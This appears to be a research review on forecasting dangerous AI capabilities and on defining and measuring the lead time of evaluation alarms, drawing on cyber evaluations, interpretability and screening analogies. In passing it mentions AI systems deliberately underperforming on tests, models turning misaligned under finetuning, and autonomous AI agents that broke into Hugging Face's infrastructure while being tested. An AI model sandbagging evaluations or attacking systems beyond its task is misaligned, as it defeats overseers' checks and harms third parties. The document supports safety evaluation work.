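Extra training or computation may give today's model a capability it narrowly lacks. Testers could then use the strengthened model as a stand-in for its successor. Snell and colleagues developed the most explicit version of this idea for capabilities on which every available model still scores at chance.

They began with pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of text. On tasks with a sudden improvement, accuracy stays at chance until the loss falls to a certain value and then starts to rise. When Snell and colleagues finetuned models on examples of the task, accuracy started to rise in weaker models, and more examples moved the turning point further. They described this as

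*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^*α* + *C*,

where *D* is the number of examples, *E* is the loss at the turning point, and *k*, *α* and *C* are constants estimated from the results. Setting *D* to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a model with no special training should begin to succeed.

Snell and colleagues tested the method by making predictions from checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and comparing them with the results of models with 7 and 13 billion. On MMLU (exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics), they could predict the turning point from models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. On CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and CoLA (grammar), they needed models trained with about half the necessary compute. If a developer's training compute grew fourfold every year, those results would mean about a year's notice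 on MMLU and less than six months on CommonsenseQA.

All of these turning points had already happened, on tasks far easier than those that worry developers now. Snell and colleagues also tried a hard programming benchmark on which every LLaMA 2 model scored close to zero. They predicted that success would begin at around 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, but they had no larger model to test this on. They also warn that finetuning on a narrow task may help less with agents, which have to combine many skills. The method has another drawback for some threats, because the developer has to train a model in a dangerous skill now to learn when ordinary models will acquire it.

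More recent work focuses on inference compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with limits of 5 to 100 million tokens per attempt. Models could summarise their earlier work when their context window filled up, and could submit multiple answers. In one version of the main experiment, they received automatic feedback on whether each answer was correct.

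Scores on mathematics, command-line and cyber tasks kept rising well beyond the token limits that published evaluations typically use, but on HealthBench, a test of medical reasoning, every model's score levelled off within the usual limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. Extra computation can make a large difference on long tasks. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. In AISI's cyber tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

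An evaluation with a large token budget will often detect a dangerous capability earlier than one with a small budget. Whether that is early warning depends on who might misuse the model. If a model can break into a network for $10 or even $60 worth of tokens, a serious attacker can already afford it. The larger budget has then revealed a capability the model has today, and an evaluation with the smaller budget detects it late. For an attacker with little money, or one who wants to make thousands of attempts, the same result can be a real advance warning, because token prices tend to fall.

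Extra computation is also an imperfect substitute for a better model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times the inference compute to perform as well. It needs even more on long, difficult tasks, where larger models gain more from each extra token. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reach higher scores when budgets are large. If today's model still fails after 100 million tokens, its successor might succeed with far fewer, so a negative result is weaker evidence of safety than a positive result is of danger. Even after a positive result, a developer can't predict when its models will show the capability without extra computation unless it also knows how quickly they are improving.

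### Extending a trend

Forecasting when a model will reach a capability requires a measure that rises steadily over several generations of models. METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt at such a measure. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. Testers collect tasks of many lengths, time human experts on them or estimate how long they would take, and run the model on each task several times. They then fit a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and find the length at which it falls to 50% or 80%.

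METR used a simpler calculation in an early protocol for testing autonomous AI. It sorted tasks into levels, each covering tasks four times as long as the level below, and added up a model's average success rates across the levels. A model that always solved tasks of a few minutes, solved half of those lasting one to four hours and almost never solved day-long ones had a horizon of 1.7 hours. METR wanted an evenly spaced measure so that developers could use it to define safety buffers and make forecasts. It also suggested, as a cautious lower limit, that a model with a horizon under one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe through autonomous action, even after a fourfold increase in effective compute.

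Once there is a trend, the formula for the length of a safety buffer also gives a forecast of when models will reach a dangerous horizon. The current horizon replaces the alert threshold, and the dangerous horizon replaces the critical threshold. The forecast assumes that the doubling time stays constant, that success on the test tasks carries over to real tasks, and that someone can identify the dangerous horizon.

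AISI's cyber trend shows how quickly the first assumption can fail. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 8 months. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* described that figure as an upper limit and told readers not to treat the report as a forecast. By February 2026, the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend implied. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

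AISI had checked whether its February estimate depended on any single model by leaving out each one in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The existing data were therefore consistent, but the check could not show that the next models would follow the same trend.

Other estimates also vary. AISI calculates from METR's data that the horizon for software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate cyber study by the safety research firm Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, so changing only the starting year shifts the estimate by more than four months.

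The token limit matters even more. AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task so that results would stay comparable over the years. It has since found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a human would take. A one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task needs millions, and a week's work needs billions. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first and understates progress more as models improve. With 50 million tokens, the horizon of the best recent models rises from about 2 hours to about 14, and the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper.

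The table shows what this does to a forecast, using an invented dangerous level of 16 hours.

| Current horizon | Doubling time | Forecast time until 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours, with 2.5 million tokens | 8 months | 24 months |
| 2 hours, with 2.5 million tokens | 4.7 months | 14 months |
| 14 hours, with 50 million tokens | 4.7 months | Less than 1 month |

A forecaster could defend any of these rows. The last row applies if attackers can spend 50 million tokens on a task, and the steeper trend would further shorten the time in that row.

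An evaluation also stops being able to measure a trend once models solve nearly all of its longest tasks. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, even under the lower limit. With almost no failures, AISI could not tell how much further the models' horizons extended. Such a test can still raise an alarm, but its results can no longer extend the trend used to estimate a date.

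*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) lists further reasons for wide error bars. Few frontier models are available to fit a trend to, and testers may not have elicited their full capabilities. Almost all the models used for the forecasts also came from a period when progress depended mainly on larger training runs. OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, suggested that progress might now come faster by a different route. AISI's doubling time fell after such reasoning models appeared, which fits the paper's expectation that its forecasts would underestimate progress.

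### Looking inside the model

All the approaches so far measure what a model does. If part of a circuit forms before the model can do anything useful with it, researchers might find that part at a checkpoint where the model still fails every behavioural test. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, surveys research on how circuits form during training and argues that this research could let developers intervene before unsafe behaviour develops.

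The best-studied case is the induction head, a component that lets a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text. According to Kendiukhov's review, Olsson and colleagues examined 34 models in 2022 and found that every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The models' ability to learn from earlier text more than doubled on the measure used. Induction heads formed at the same time as the ability improved, so finding one gives no advance warning. Simpler heads that attend to the previous token formed earlier, and Howe tested these as a precursor. Howe also found them in models that never developed the ability, so their presence can at most indicate that the ability might develop.

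Internal signals are also easy to misread. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier, to detect a piece of information in the model's internal activity. Kendiukhov points out that a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information, and that a powerful probe may have learned to do the task itself. Researchers can test whether a component affects the answer by copying its activity from a run where the model answers correctly into one where it doesn't, and checking whether the answer changes. This is stronger evidence, but tracing a whole circuit this way still takes a lot of manual work.

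Researchers usually identify a circuit by studying a model that already has the ability, and only then can they look for the circuit's early parts in other models. The method could therefore warn a developer about its next training run, or help other developers recognize the warning signs. It is much less likely to warn anyone about the first model to acquire a dangerous capability, unless a smaller, safer model forms the same circuit for a harmless version of the task. The method requires access to the model's weights, and following a circuit as it forms also requires checkpoints from the training run.

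Pretraining loss is a cruder signal, but it takes much less work to collect because developers already record it throughout training. Kendiukhov reports evidence that it predicts later abilities better than the number of parameters does. If earlier models began to succeed at a task when their loss fell to a certain value, a developer can use the training schedule to estimate when a new model will reach that value. This is the only internal signal that can readily give a date. The comparison works only if the losses are measured on the same text, which is why Snell and colleagues switched to a shared set of text when they compared two families of models trained on different data. Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect anything a model gains later from finetuning, better tools or more computation at the time of use.

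## How is lead time defined and calculated?

Whichever signal an evaluation relies on, its alarm has a date, and working out how early it came is a matter of subtraction. For a target event on date *E* and an alarm on date *A*,

lead time = *E* − *A*.

To compare two evaluations, researchers can apply both to the same line of models (one developer's successive models, for example) and count back from the same event. The lead-time gain is the new test's lead time minus the standard's:

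(*E* − *A*_new) − (*E* − *A*_standard) = *A*_standard − *A*_new.

The event date cancels when one test's lead time is subtracted from the other's, so if the standard test raises its alarm on 1 September and the new test on 1 June, the gain is three months whenever the event occurs. If the event occurs on 1 July, however, the new test gives a month's warning and the standard test is two months late. If it occurs on 1 May, both alarms are late, and the new test only detects the capability sooner. If the event never occurs, both alarms are false, and the new test only raises its false alarm earlier.

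### Choosing a clock

Developers need calendar time to put safeguards in place, but many experiments measure lead time in training steps. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting points. The precursor appeared a median of 975 steps before the copying ability, or about 15% of the training run. This gap held only for similar training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model, made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the amount of text used per step had almost the same effect.

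The precursor's timing was more stable as a proportion of the time the ability took to emerge, typically about 84% across 80 runs. If the same were true of a large training run, which nobody has shown, a precursor on day 42 would mean the ability was due around day 50, giving eight days' warning.

Lead time measured in training compute or model releases also needs converting to calendar time. If a warning comes one doubling of training compute before the event, a developer whose compute quadruples every year has six months, while one whose compute doubles every year has a year. A warning "one model release ahead" could mean six weeks or eight months. These units work well enough for comparing two signals within one training run, but a developer can't tell from them alone how long it has.

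Lead time also depends on which date counts as the warning. Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 February, tests it on 20 February, releases it on 15 March and publishes the test results on 30 March. Any of the four dates could be used. If researchers use the testing date for a new evaluation and the publication date for the standard, the new one appears to warn 38 days earlier, even if the developer ran both on the same afternoon. The most useful date is when the result reached someone who could act on it. For the developer that may be 20 February, and for a government that relies on published reports it is 30 March. Researchers who run a new test on an old model sometimes have only the release date. Using it assumes that the test could have existed at the time and that someone would have run it.

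The end date can be just as ambiguous. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (2014) describes a system for forecasting civil unrest that counts lead time to the day a source reports an event, not the day it happens. Under that rule, if a protest happens on Tuesday and is reported on Thursday, a forecast made on Wednesday has a lead time of one day. This is reasonable for analysts who want to learn of an event before news outlets report it, but not for anyone hoping to prevent the event.

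*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in hospital records. Doctors often suspect an illness, order tests and start treatment before the record shows a diagnosis, so lead time counted to the recorded diagnosis can include days when doctors already suspected the illness. One example is an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The score fell to 0.47 when researchers excluded predictions made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment. An updated version lost very little in a similar check, so evaluators have to test for the problem in each case.

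The same could happen at an AI company. Suppose its engineers notice in their daily work that a model is good at hacking, and the company formally confirms this a month later. An alarm during that month would have a positive lead time, but the company would learn nothing new from it.

### When the dates are only approximate

As with the Pythia checkpoints, testing at intervals leaves the date of an event uncertain, and sometimes also whether an alarm came before it. Suppose a test for the target event is negative on 1 October and positive on 1 January. An alarm on 1 July came three to six months early, but one on 1 November could have come before or after the event. Under a cautious rule suggested by Yang and colleagues, an alarm counts as anticipating a change only if it comes no later than the last negative check, and an alarm between the last negative and first positive checks is indeterminate.

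*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the spacing between checkpoints can matter. The researchers studied models that start giving harmful answers on many subjects after finetuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice. Every ten training steps, they measured the share of misaligned answers and also predicted it from the model's internal activity. The event was the first checkpoint where the measured share exceeded 6%, and the alarm was the first checkpoint where the predicted share exceeded 6%.

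The monitor classified 98% of checkpoints correctly as dangerous or safe, but it gave little advance warning. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, its alarm came early four times, at the same checkpoint as the event 16 times and late four times. The median lead time was zero and the mean was 0.4 steps. Since the checkpoints were ten steps apart, a lead time of zero means only that the alarm and the event were less than ten steps apart, in either order. A mean of 0.4 steps over 24 runs is about ten steps in total, so it would disappear if a single alarm had come one checkpoint later. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor mainly for screening checkpoints with few resources, rather than for consistent advance warning.

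### Missed events and averages

Every run that became dangerous in that experiment eventually set off an alarm. Most tests miss some events altogether, and there is no single convention for handling them. *AIGS* (2026), which concerns sudden changes in data streams, averages lead time only over events that triggered an alarm. It cautions that this average does not penalise missed events and must be read with the detection and false-alarm rates. Howe gives late alarms a lead time of zero and records an event without an alarm as a miss.

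How lead time is defined and calculated can change which test appears to give earlier warning. In this invented example, two tests cover five model lines, and the target event occurs in all five.

| Model line | Standard test's lead time | New test's lead time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 months | 7 months |
| B | 4 months | 6 months |
| C | 4 months | 5 months |
| D | 3 months | No alarm |
| E | 4 months | No alarm |
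| Mean, leaving out misses | 4.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Mean, counting misses as zero | 4.0 months | 3.6 months |
| Median, counting misses as zero | 4 months | 5 months |

The new test's mean lead time is two months longer than the current standard's if misses are left out, and slightly shorter if they count as zero. Both ways of calculating the mean are correct. The first gives six months for the new test, which is the average time a developer has once the test has raised an alarm. The second gives 3.6 months, which is the average warning a developer can expect without knowing whether the test will catch the event. The median is higher for the new test because it depends only on the middle value, and the new test missed fewer than half of the events.

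American tornado forecasters have decades of experience with this problem. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, explain that until October 2007 the official average gave a lead time of zero to any tornado without a warning in advance. That made it equal to

share of tornadoes warned in advance × mean lead time of those warnings.

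Between 1986 and 2011, the share of tornadoes with advance warning rose from 26% to 70%. The mean lead time of those warnings showed no significant trend and averaged 18.8 minutes. Multiplying the two gives about 5 minutes for 1986 and 13 for 2011. This combined figure rose because forecasters gave advance warning of more tornadoes, but on its own it could suggest that warnings were coming much earlier. It is therefore better to report the two numbers separately. For the new test in the table, the share is 60% and the mean lead time is six months.

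A few extreme values can also distort the mean. In *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026), a study of hardware fault warnings, the detector with the longest mean lead time had a mean of seven time windows but a median of 1.5. Most of the other detectors had a median of zero, so for at least half of the faults their first alert came at the onset or later.

Very early alarms may also be luck. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, tested monitors that try to predict when a language model will get stuck repeating itself. If the repetition starts late in a response, even a random alarm has a good chance of coming before it. They therefore compared each monitor with random alarms set to the same false-alarm limit. On two of three models, their monitors clearly beat random alarms, with a median first alarm 137 to 232 tokens before the repetition began. On the third,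 the median first alarm came after the repetition had begun.

### How late does an imperfect test detect a threshold?

An alarm can be late even when developers test constantly, because a test may fail to detect what a model can do. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this delay mathematically. It puts all levels of danger on a single scale, *y*, where an AI model's true level is *y*ₜ. Tests are spread along the scale, and the test sensitivity *r*(*y*) is the rate at which they detect that a model has reached level *y*. The paper assumes that no test gives a false positive, so tests for levels above *y*ₜ never give a positive result.

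The testers' estimate of the danger, *ŷ*, is the highest level that any test detects. The estimate is no higher than some level *x* only if every test between *x* and *y*ₜ fails. The probability of that is

P(*ŷ* ≤ *x*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *x* to *y*ₜ.

If the sensitivity is constant, the integral is just *r* times the distance between *x* and *y*ₜ. The probability that testers have detected the crossing of a danger threshold *y*\* is therefore

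1 − exp(−*r* × (*y*ₜ − *y*\*)).

Suppose *r* is 2 per unit of danger. The probability of detection is then zero at the threshold, 1 − *e*⁻¹ (about 63%) when a system is half a unit past it, 86% at one unit past, and 95% at one and a half.

In the model, the estimate's bias is its average distance from the true level. With constant sensitivity, the estimate soon settles at about 1/*r* below the true level, or half a unit when *r* is 2. The average delay in detecting a crossing is also 1/*r*, provided the tests extend far enough up the scale. If *r* is 2 and danger rises by one unit a year, testers would detect the crossing six months late on average.

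Bova and colleagues compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. The expected lags are 0.5 and 1.5 units, a ratio of three rather than four, because the lag is averaged only over detected crossings and the less sensitive tests never detect just under 10% of them. In another scenario, where sensitivity drops sharply one unit above the threshold, the less sensitive tests miss 40% of crossings, yet their expected lag falls from 1.5 to 1.27 units. Leaving out misses makes a worse test look faster, as it did with the five model lines.

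All of these figures measure delay after a model has crossed the threshold. An evaluation can give advance warning only if its alert threshold is lower than the critical one. With a safety buffer of *b* units between the two thresholds, the probability of an alarm before the model reaches the critical threshold is 1 − exp(−*r* × *b*), and the average lead time is *b* − 1/*r*, counting late alarms as negative.

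| Safety buffer | Chance of alarm in time, *r* = 2 | Average lead time, *r* = 2 | Chance of alarm in time, *r* = 0.5 | Average lead time, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | −0.5 units | 0% | −2 units |
| 0.5 units | 63% | 0 | 22% | −1.5 units |
| 1 unit | 86% | +0.5 units | 39% | −1 unit |
| 2 units | 98% | +1.5 units | 63% | 0 |

The more sensitive test gives 1.5 units more lead time in every row, but that gain can range from a shorter delay to a useful warning. A developer can also get the same average lead time from the weaker test by making its buffer 1.5 units longer. The earlier calculation of how long a buffer lasts left out the delay from missed detections, since it assumed that the first test after a model crossed the alert threshold would detect the crossing.

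The model is more useful for reasoning about tests than for calculating a real test's lead time. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR and concluded that it would be hard to infer *r* from them. Real tests can also give false positives, and an AI system that deliberately underperforms could make a test less sensitive just as the system becomes more dangerous.

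### Usable warning

A warning helps only if there is time to act on it. If safeguards take time *S* to put in place, then

usable warning = *E* − *A* − *S*.

This sets a deadline of *E* − *S* for the alarm. Researchers who study fusion reactors score alarms this way. *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (2026) covers disruptions, in which a reactor suddenly loses control of its hot plasma. An alarm counts as a detection only if it leaves operators the number of milliseconds they need to respond, and it gets no extra credit for coming earlier than that.

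Under the same rule, which test is better for the five model lines depends on how long safeguards take. If they take three months, the standard test warns in time for all five lines and the new test for three. If they take five months, the standard test warns in time only for line A, while the new test still does so for three. Neither test is better in general, and a developer could not tell from an average lead time which one suits its safeguards.

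Outside evaluators also lose time before any alarm because they cannot start testing until a developer gives them access to a model. The blogger miclchen collected the access periods that developers and testers have published in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before release. If the release was the event to prepare for, any alarm in those results left six days to act.

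That was apparently the longest documented access period among recent models. AISI had three working days for Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of that model because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. By comparison, the EU's code of practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. miclchen compiled the list with an AI model and spot-checked it, and many developers disclose no access period, so the list may not be representative. But Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, also reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks. Testers often share a single connection to the model with a usage cap, which limits how thorough they can be.

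A delay that affects two tests equally doesn't change the lead-time gain, but it reduces the usable warning from both. Limited testing time before release can also affect them unequally. Suppose testers get a model 10 working days before its release, and the standard test takes 5 working days while a more sensitive new test takes 15. If both turn positive for the first time on this model, only the standard test's result arrives before the release. The new test gives earlier warning only if it would already have turned positive on a previous model.

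Some evaluators want to start testing during training. Axios quotes Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, who argues that a capable misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal testing. If he is right, even a result that arrives well before release could be too late.

### Two biases from cancer screening

Doctors have studied early detection for much longer than AI researchers have, but they use "lead time" differently. *An ongoing case-control study to evaluate the NHS breast screening programme* defines it as how much earlier screening leads to a diagnosis than waiting for symptoms would. In AI evaluation terms, this is a lead-time gain, with diagnosis after symptoms appear as the current standard.

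Lead time is harder to measure in medicine because, once screening has found a tumour, nobody can observe when the patient would have noticed symptoms. *Evaluation of the Slovenian Breast Cancer Screening Programme* therefore estimated each woman's lead time from a model of tumour growth. The median was 1.23 years, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.48 to 2.53 years. AI researchers can avoid this problem by running both tests on the same models and recording when each test first gives a warning.

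Lead-time bias makes early detection look beneficial even when it does not change the outcome. *Estimating the Benefits of Oral Cancer Screening* gives the example of a patient whose cancer is found three years earlier but who dies at the same age as they would have otherwise, so survival after diagnosis is three years longer. To avoid the bias, researchers often compare death rates in screened and unscreened groups, and trials sometimes count survival from the day patients were assigned to a group.

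If a new AI evaluation raises its alarm three months earlier than the current standard and an attack still happens on the same day, the time between alarm and attack grows by three months. The longer interval shows that the alarm came earlier, but not that it delayed or prevented any harm. To show that, researchers would have to compare outcomes, such as whether safeguards were ready or how much damage occurred. To learn whether a warning delayed an attack, they should measure the time to the attack from a date that neither test can change, such as the start of training.

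Length bias affects which cases a test detects. According to *The screening mammography paradox*, it matters more than lead-time bias, at least for breast cancer. A scan can detect slow-growing tumours for longer before they cause symptoms, so periodic screening is more likely to find them than fast-growing ones, which may appear and cause symptoms between two scans.

Slowly developing precursors of dangerous AI capabilities could be over-represented among detected cases in the same way. Suppose a developer tests every six months. In half of its model lines (the slow ones), the precursor appears 12 months before the dangerous capability, and in the other half (the fast ones), only two months before. The tests always catch the precursor in time in slow lines, with an average lead time of nine months. In fast lines they catch it in time in a third of cases, with an average lead time of one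 month. Three-quarters of the detected cases are slow, and the average lead time among detected cases is seven months. Counting misses as zero lowers the average to 4.7 months, but this still greatly overstates the warning for a fast line, where the developer gets none in two-thirds of cases.

In most of their experiments, Nghiem and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, and the internal change they were tracking built up over about 60 steps. When they finetuned the whole model instead, the change levelled off within ten steps. Their checkpoints were ten steps apart, which was too infrequent to show it building up.

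## Which event is the warning measured against?

All these calculations start from a known event date. For a dangerous AI capability, researchers have at least five dates to choose from: when a model first has the capability, when it passes a set score on a benchmark, when its developer declares that the model has reached a threshold, when a trial shows the model helps people in practice, and when the model contributes to real harm. These dates can be months apart, and they don't always come in that order.

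### Dating each event

The moment a model first gains a capability is often what matters most for safety, but nobody can observe it. A successful test shows only that the model had the capability by that date. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Its performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected further gains with more. The model failed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack focused on industrial control systems. AISI did not take this as proof that the model lacked the skills to attack such systems, because it had got stuck on the ordinary IT sections. A newer checkpoint of the same model, which AISI tested later, completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in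 3 of 10.

The date is even less certain when a model gets only a few attempts. AISI gave GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, five attempts at The Last Ones with the full 100 million tokens. None succeeded, but a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would fail all five 59% of the time.

Better elicitation can also make the event's date earlier. Suppose an alarm on 1 March comes three months before the first successful demonstration on 1 June. A year later, researchers give an old model better tools and find that it could already do the task when its developer finished training it on 1 January. The alarm was therefore two months late, although nobody could have known that at the time.

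A benchmark score is much easier to date, because anyone with access to the model and the test can check it. The event still needs an exact rule. The earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint qualifies if the rule is "completes The Last Ones at least once in ten attempts", but only the newer checkpoint qualifies if the rule is "completes it more than half the time". Meeting either rule does not show that the model is dangerous in practice. The simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts, so AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

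A model can also reach a score because its training data included the answers, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known software flaws. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built another version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra still did much better than OpenAI's previous model, but a researcher who had used the original score as the target event would have had to check whether contamination had raised it.

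A developer's declaration has an exact public date, which the developer chooses. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level for cyber. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, after several days of evaluations. On 1 September, it declared that Astra did meet the threshold. "Cannot rule out" and "has reached" are different events, in this case 25 days apart.

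A precautionary classification is sometimes mistaken for a confirmed capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company treated the model as High in cyber as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. On the same day, chief executive Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). A researcher who relied on Altman's post would record a capability that OpenAI had not established.

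Declarations by different companies are also hard to compare because their thresholds differ. In the Frontier Model Forum's side-by-side list of cyber thresholds, Amazon's covers models that help a moderately skilled attacker find and exploit new, high-value flaws, while one of Meta's requires a model to automate the compromise of a corporate network protected to best-practice standards. Several companies specify "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, which leaves each of them to judge how much is enough. A company may therefore be the first to declare a threshold reached because its model is the most capable, its threshold is the lowest or its staff are the most cautious.

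A company may also say in advance that it expects to make a declaration. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it predicted that its models would cross the High cyber threshold "in the near future". A warning from an outside evaluation in December would have preceded the February decision by about two months, but OpenAI already expected that decision.

A trial more directly tests whether a model helps people do harm. But its date depends on when someone pays for it, recruits participants and analyses the results, and developers may have newer models by then. For example, the laboratory trial that Google considered when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro had tested earlier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

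Researchers also have to decide how large an effect counts. In a Google study of whether its models could change beliefs and behaviour, some of the 610 participants talked to a chatbot, while others read flashcards with common arguments. Both Gemini 2.5 Pro and versions of Gemini 3 Pro differed significantly from the flashcards on most measures, but not from each other. The results were not near Google's alert thresholds. An event defined as a significant effect compared with ordinary materials had therefore already happened with the older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but one defined as an effect large enough to need stronger safeguards had not happened with either model.

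A real incident can have several possible dates, because it unfolds over time and people learn of it in stages. Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) on 13 November, about two months after it first detected suspicious activity. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, has even more possible dates. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into the company's infrastructure, but the company did not know which model was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) identified the attackers as its own models, which it had been testing on a cyber benchmark. OpenAI later dated the break-in to 11–13 July and its own detection of suspicious activity to 19 July, and traced related behaviour by its AI agents back to May.

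Whether harm happens depends on more than the model. OpenAI was running these models without its usual cyber safeguards, and it believes the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. With those safeguards in place, the same models might have been just as capable but caused no incident to measure the warning against.

### One developer or the whole field

Each of these events can happen once for each developer and once for the field as a whole. An Anthropic model was the first from any developer to complete The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 appears to have been the first OpenAI model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts when AISI tested it alongside the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint.

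A developer preparing safeguards for its own models needs warning before the event occurs in those models. A government or a hospital needs warning before it occurs in any developer's models, because attackers can use whichever suitable model they can get. The first event in the field can't come later than any one developer's, so a warning that comes before a particular company's event may still come too late for everyone else.

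Suppose company X's models raise an alarm on 1 March and reach the critical threshold on 1 September, while company Y's models raise an alarm on 1 June and reach the threshold on 1 July. The lead time is six months for X and one month for Y. For the field as a whole, it is four months, from the first alarm (X's in March) to the first event (Y's in July). That is the right figure for a government that acts on the first alarm from any company. But it is a poor guide to how quickly the capability follows an alarm within one line of models, because it measures from one company's alarm to another's event.

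Field-wide events are also scarce. Only one model can be the first to complete The Last Ones, but several developers' models may complete it later, giving researchers several lead times to compare. These lead times are not fully independent, because developers use similar training methods and sometimes make similar advances at about the same time.

A researcher can have a date for the field as a whole before having one for a particular developer. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI system, but the public could not link it to a line of models until OpenAI's announcement five days later.

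### One signal, six lead times

OpenAI's decision on 5 February 2026 to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High has a firm date, which makes it a convenient signal for testing the effect of these choices. The table gives its lead time for each of six events.

| Event | Whose model | Date | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic detects activity from the espionage campaign | Anthropic's | Mid-September 2025 | About −143 days |
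| Anthropic reports the campaign | Anthropic's | 13 November 2025 | −84 days |
| AISI reports the first completion of The Last Ones | Anthropic's | On or after 7 April 2026 | At least 61 days |
| The attack on Hugging Face begins | OpenAI's | 11 July 2026 | 156 days |
| OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | OpenAI's | 7 August 2026 | 183 days |
| OpenAI declares Astra Critical | OpenAI's | 1 September 2026 | 208 days |

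The same signal was nearly five months late or nearly seven months early, depending on which event it was measured against. The lead time in the Hugging Face row could be ten days longer if the researcher counted to the day OpenAI publicly identified its models instead of the day the break-in began.

The table shows that lead time depends on how the event is defined. It is not evidence that the signal predicted any of these events. Anyone who picks the events afterwards can find some that followed the signal, especially when AI cyber capabilities are rising quickly. An arbitrary signal on 5 January would have given 31 more days of lead time in every row, even though it contained no information about cyber capabilities.

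The signal and the events also concern different models. OpenAI attributes the attack on Hugging Face to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release, not to GPT-5.3-Codex. The last two rows at least come from one developer and use one published set of levels, in which High should normally come before Critical. But a single interval between two models is weak evidence of how long the next one will be.

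### Lead times counted to different events

These differences make lead times from separate publications hard to compare. Suppose the developers of a new test report that it gave warning nine months before an attack. An earlier report on the standard test gives a lead time of four months, counted to the day a company declared that its model had reached a threshold. The new test seems to warn five months earlier, but the two lead times are counted to different events.

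If the declaration came six months before the attack, however, the order reverses. With the attack on 1 December, the dates would be:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 February | Standard test raises its alarm |
| 1 March | New test raises its alarm |
| 1 June | Company declares the threshold reached |
| 1 December | Attack |

The standard test's alarm came ten months before the attack, one month earlier than the new test's. In general,

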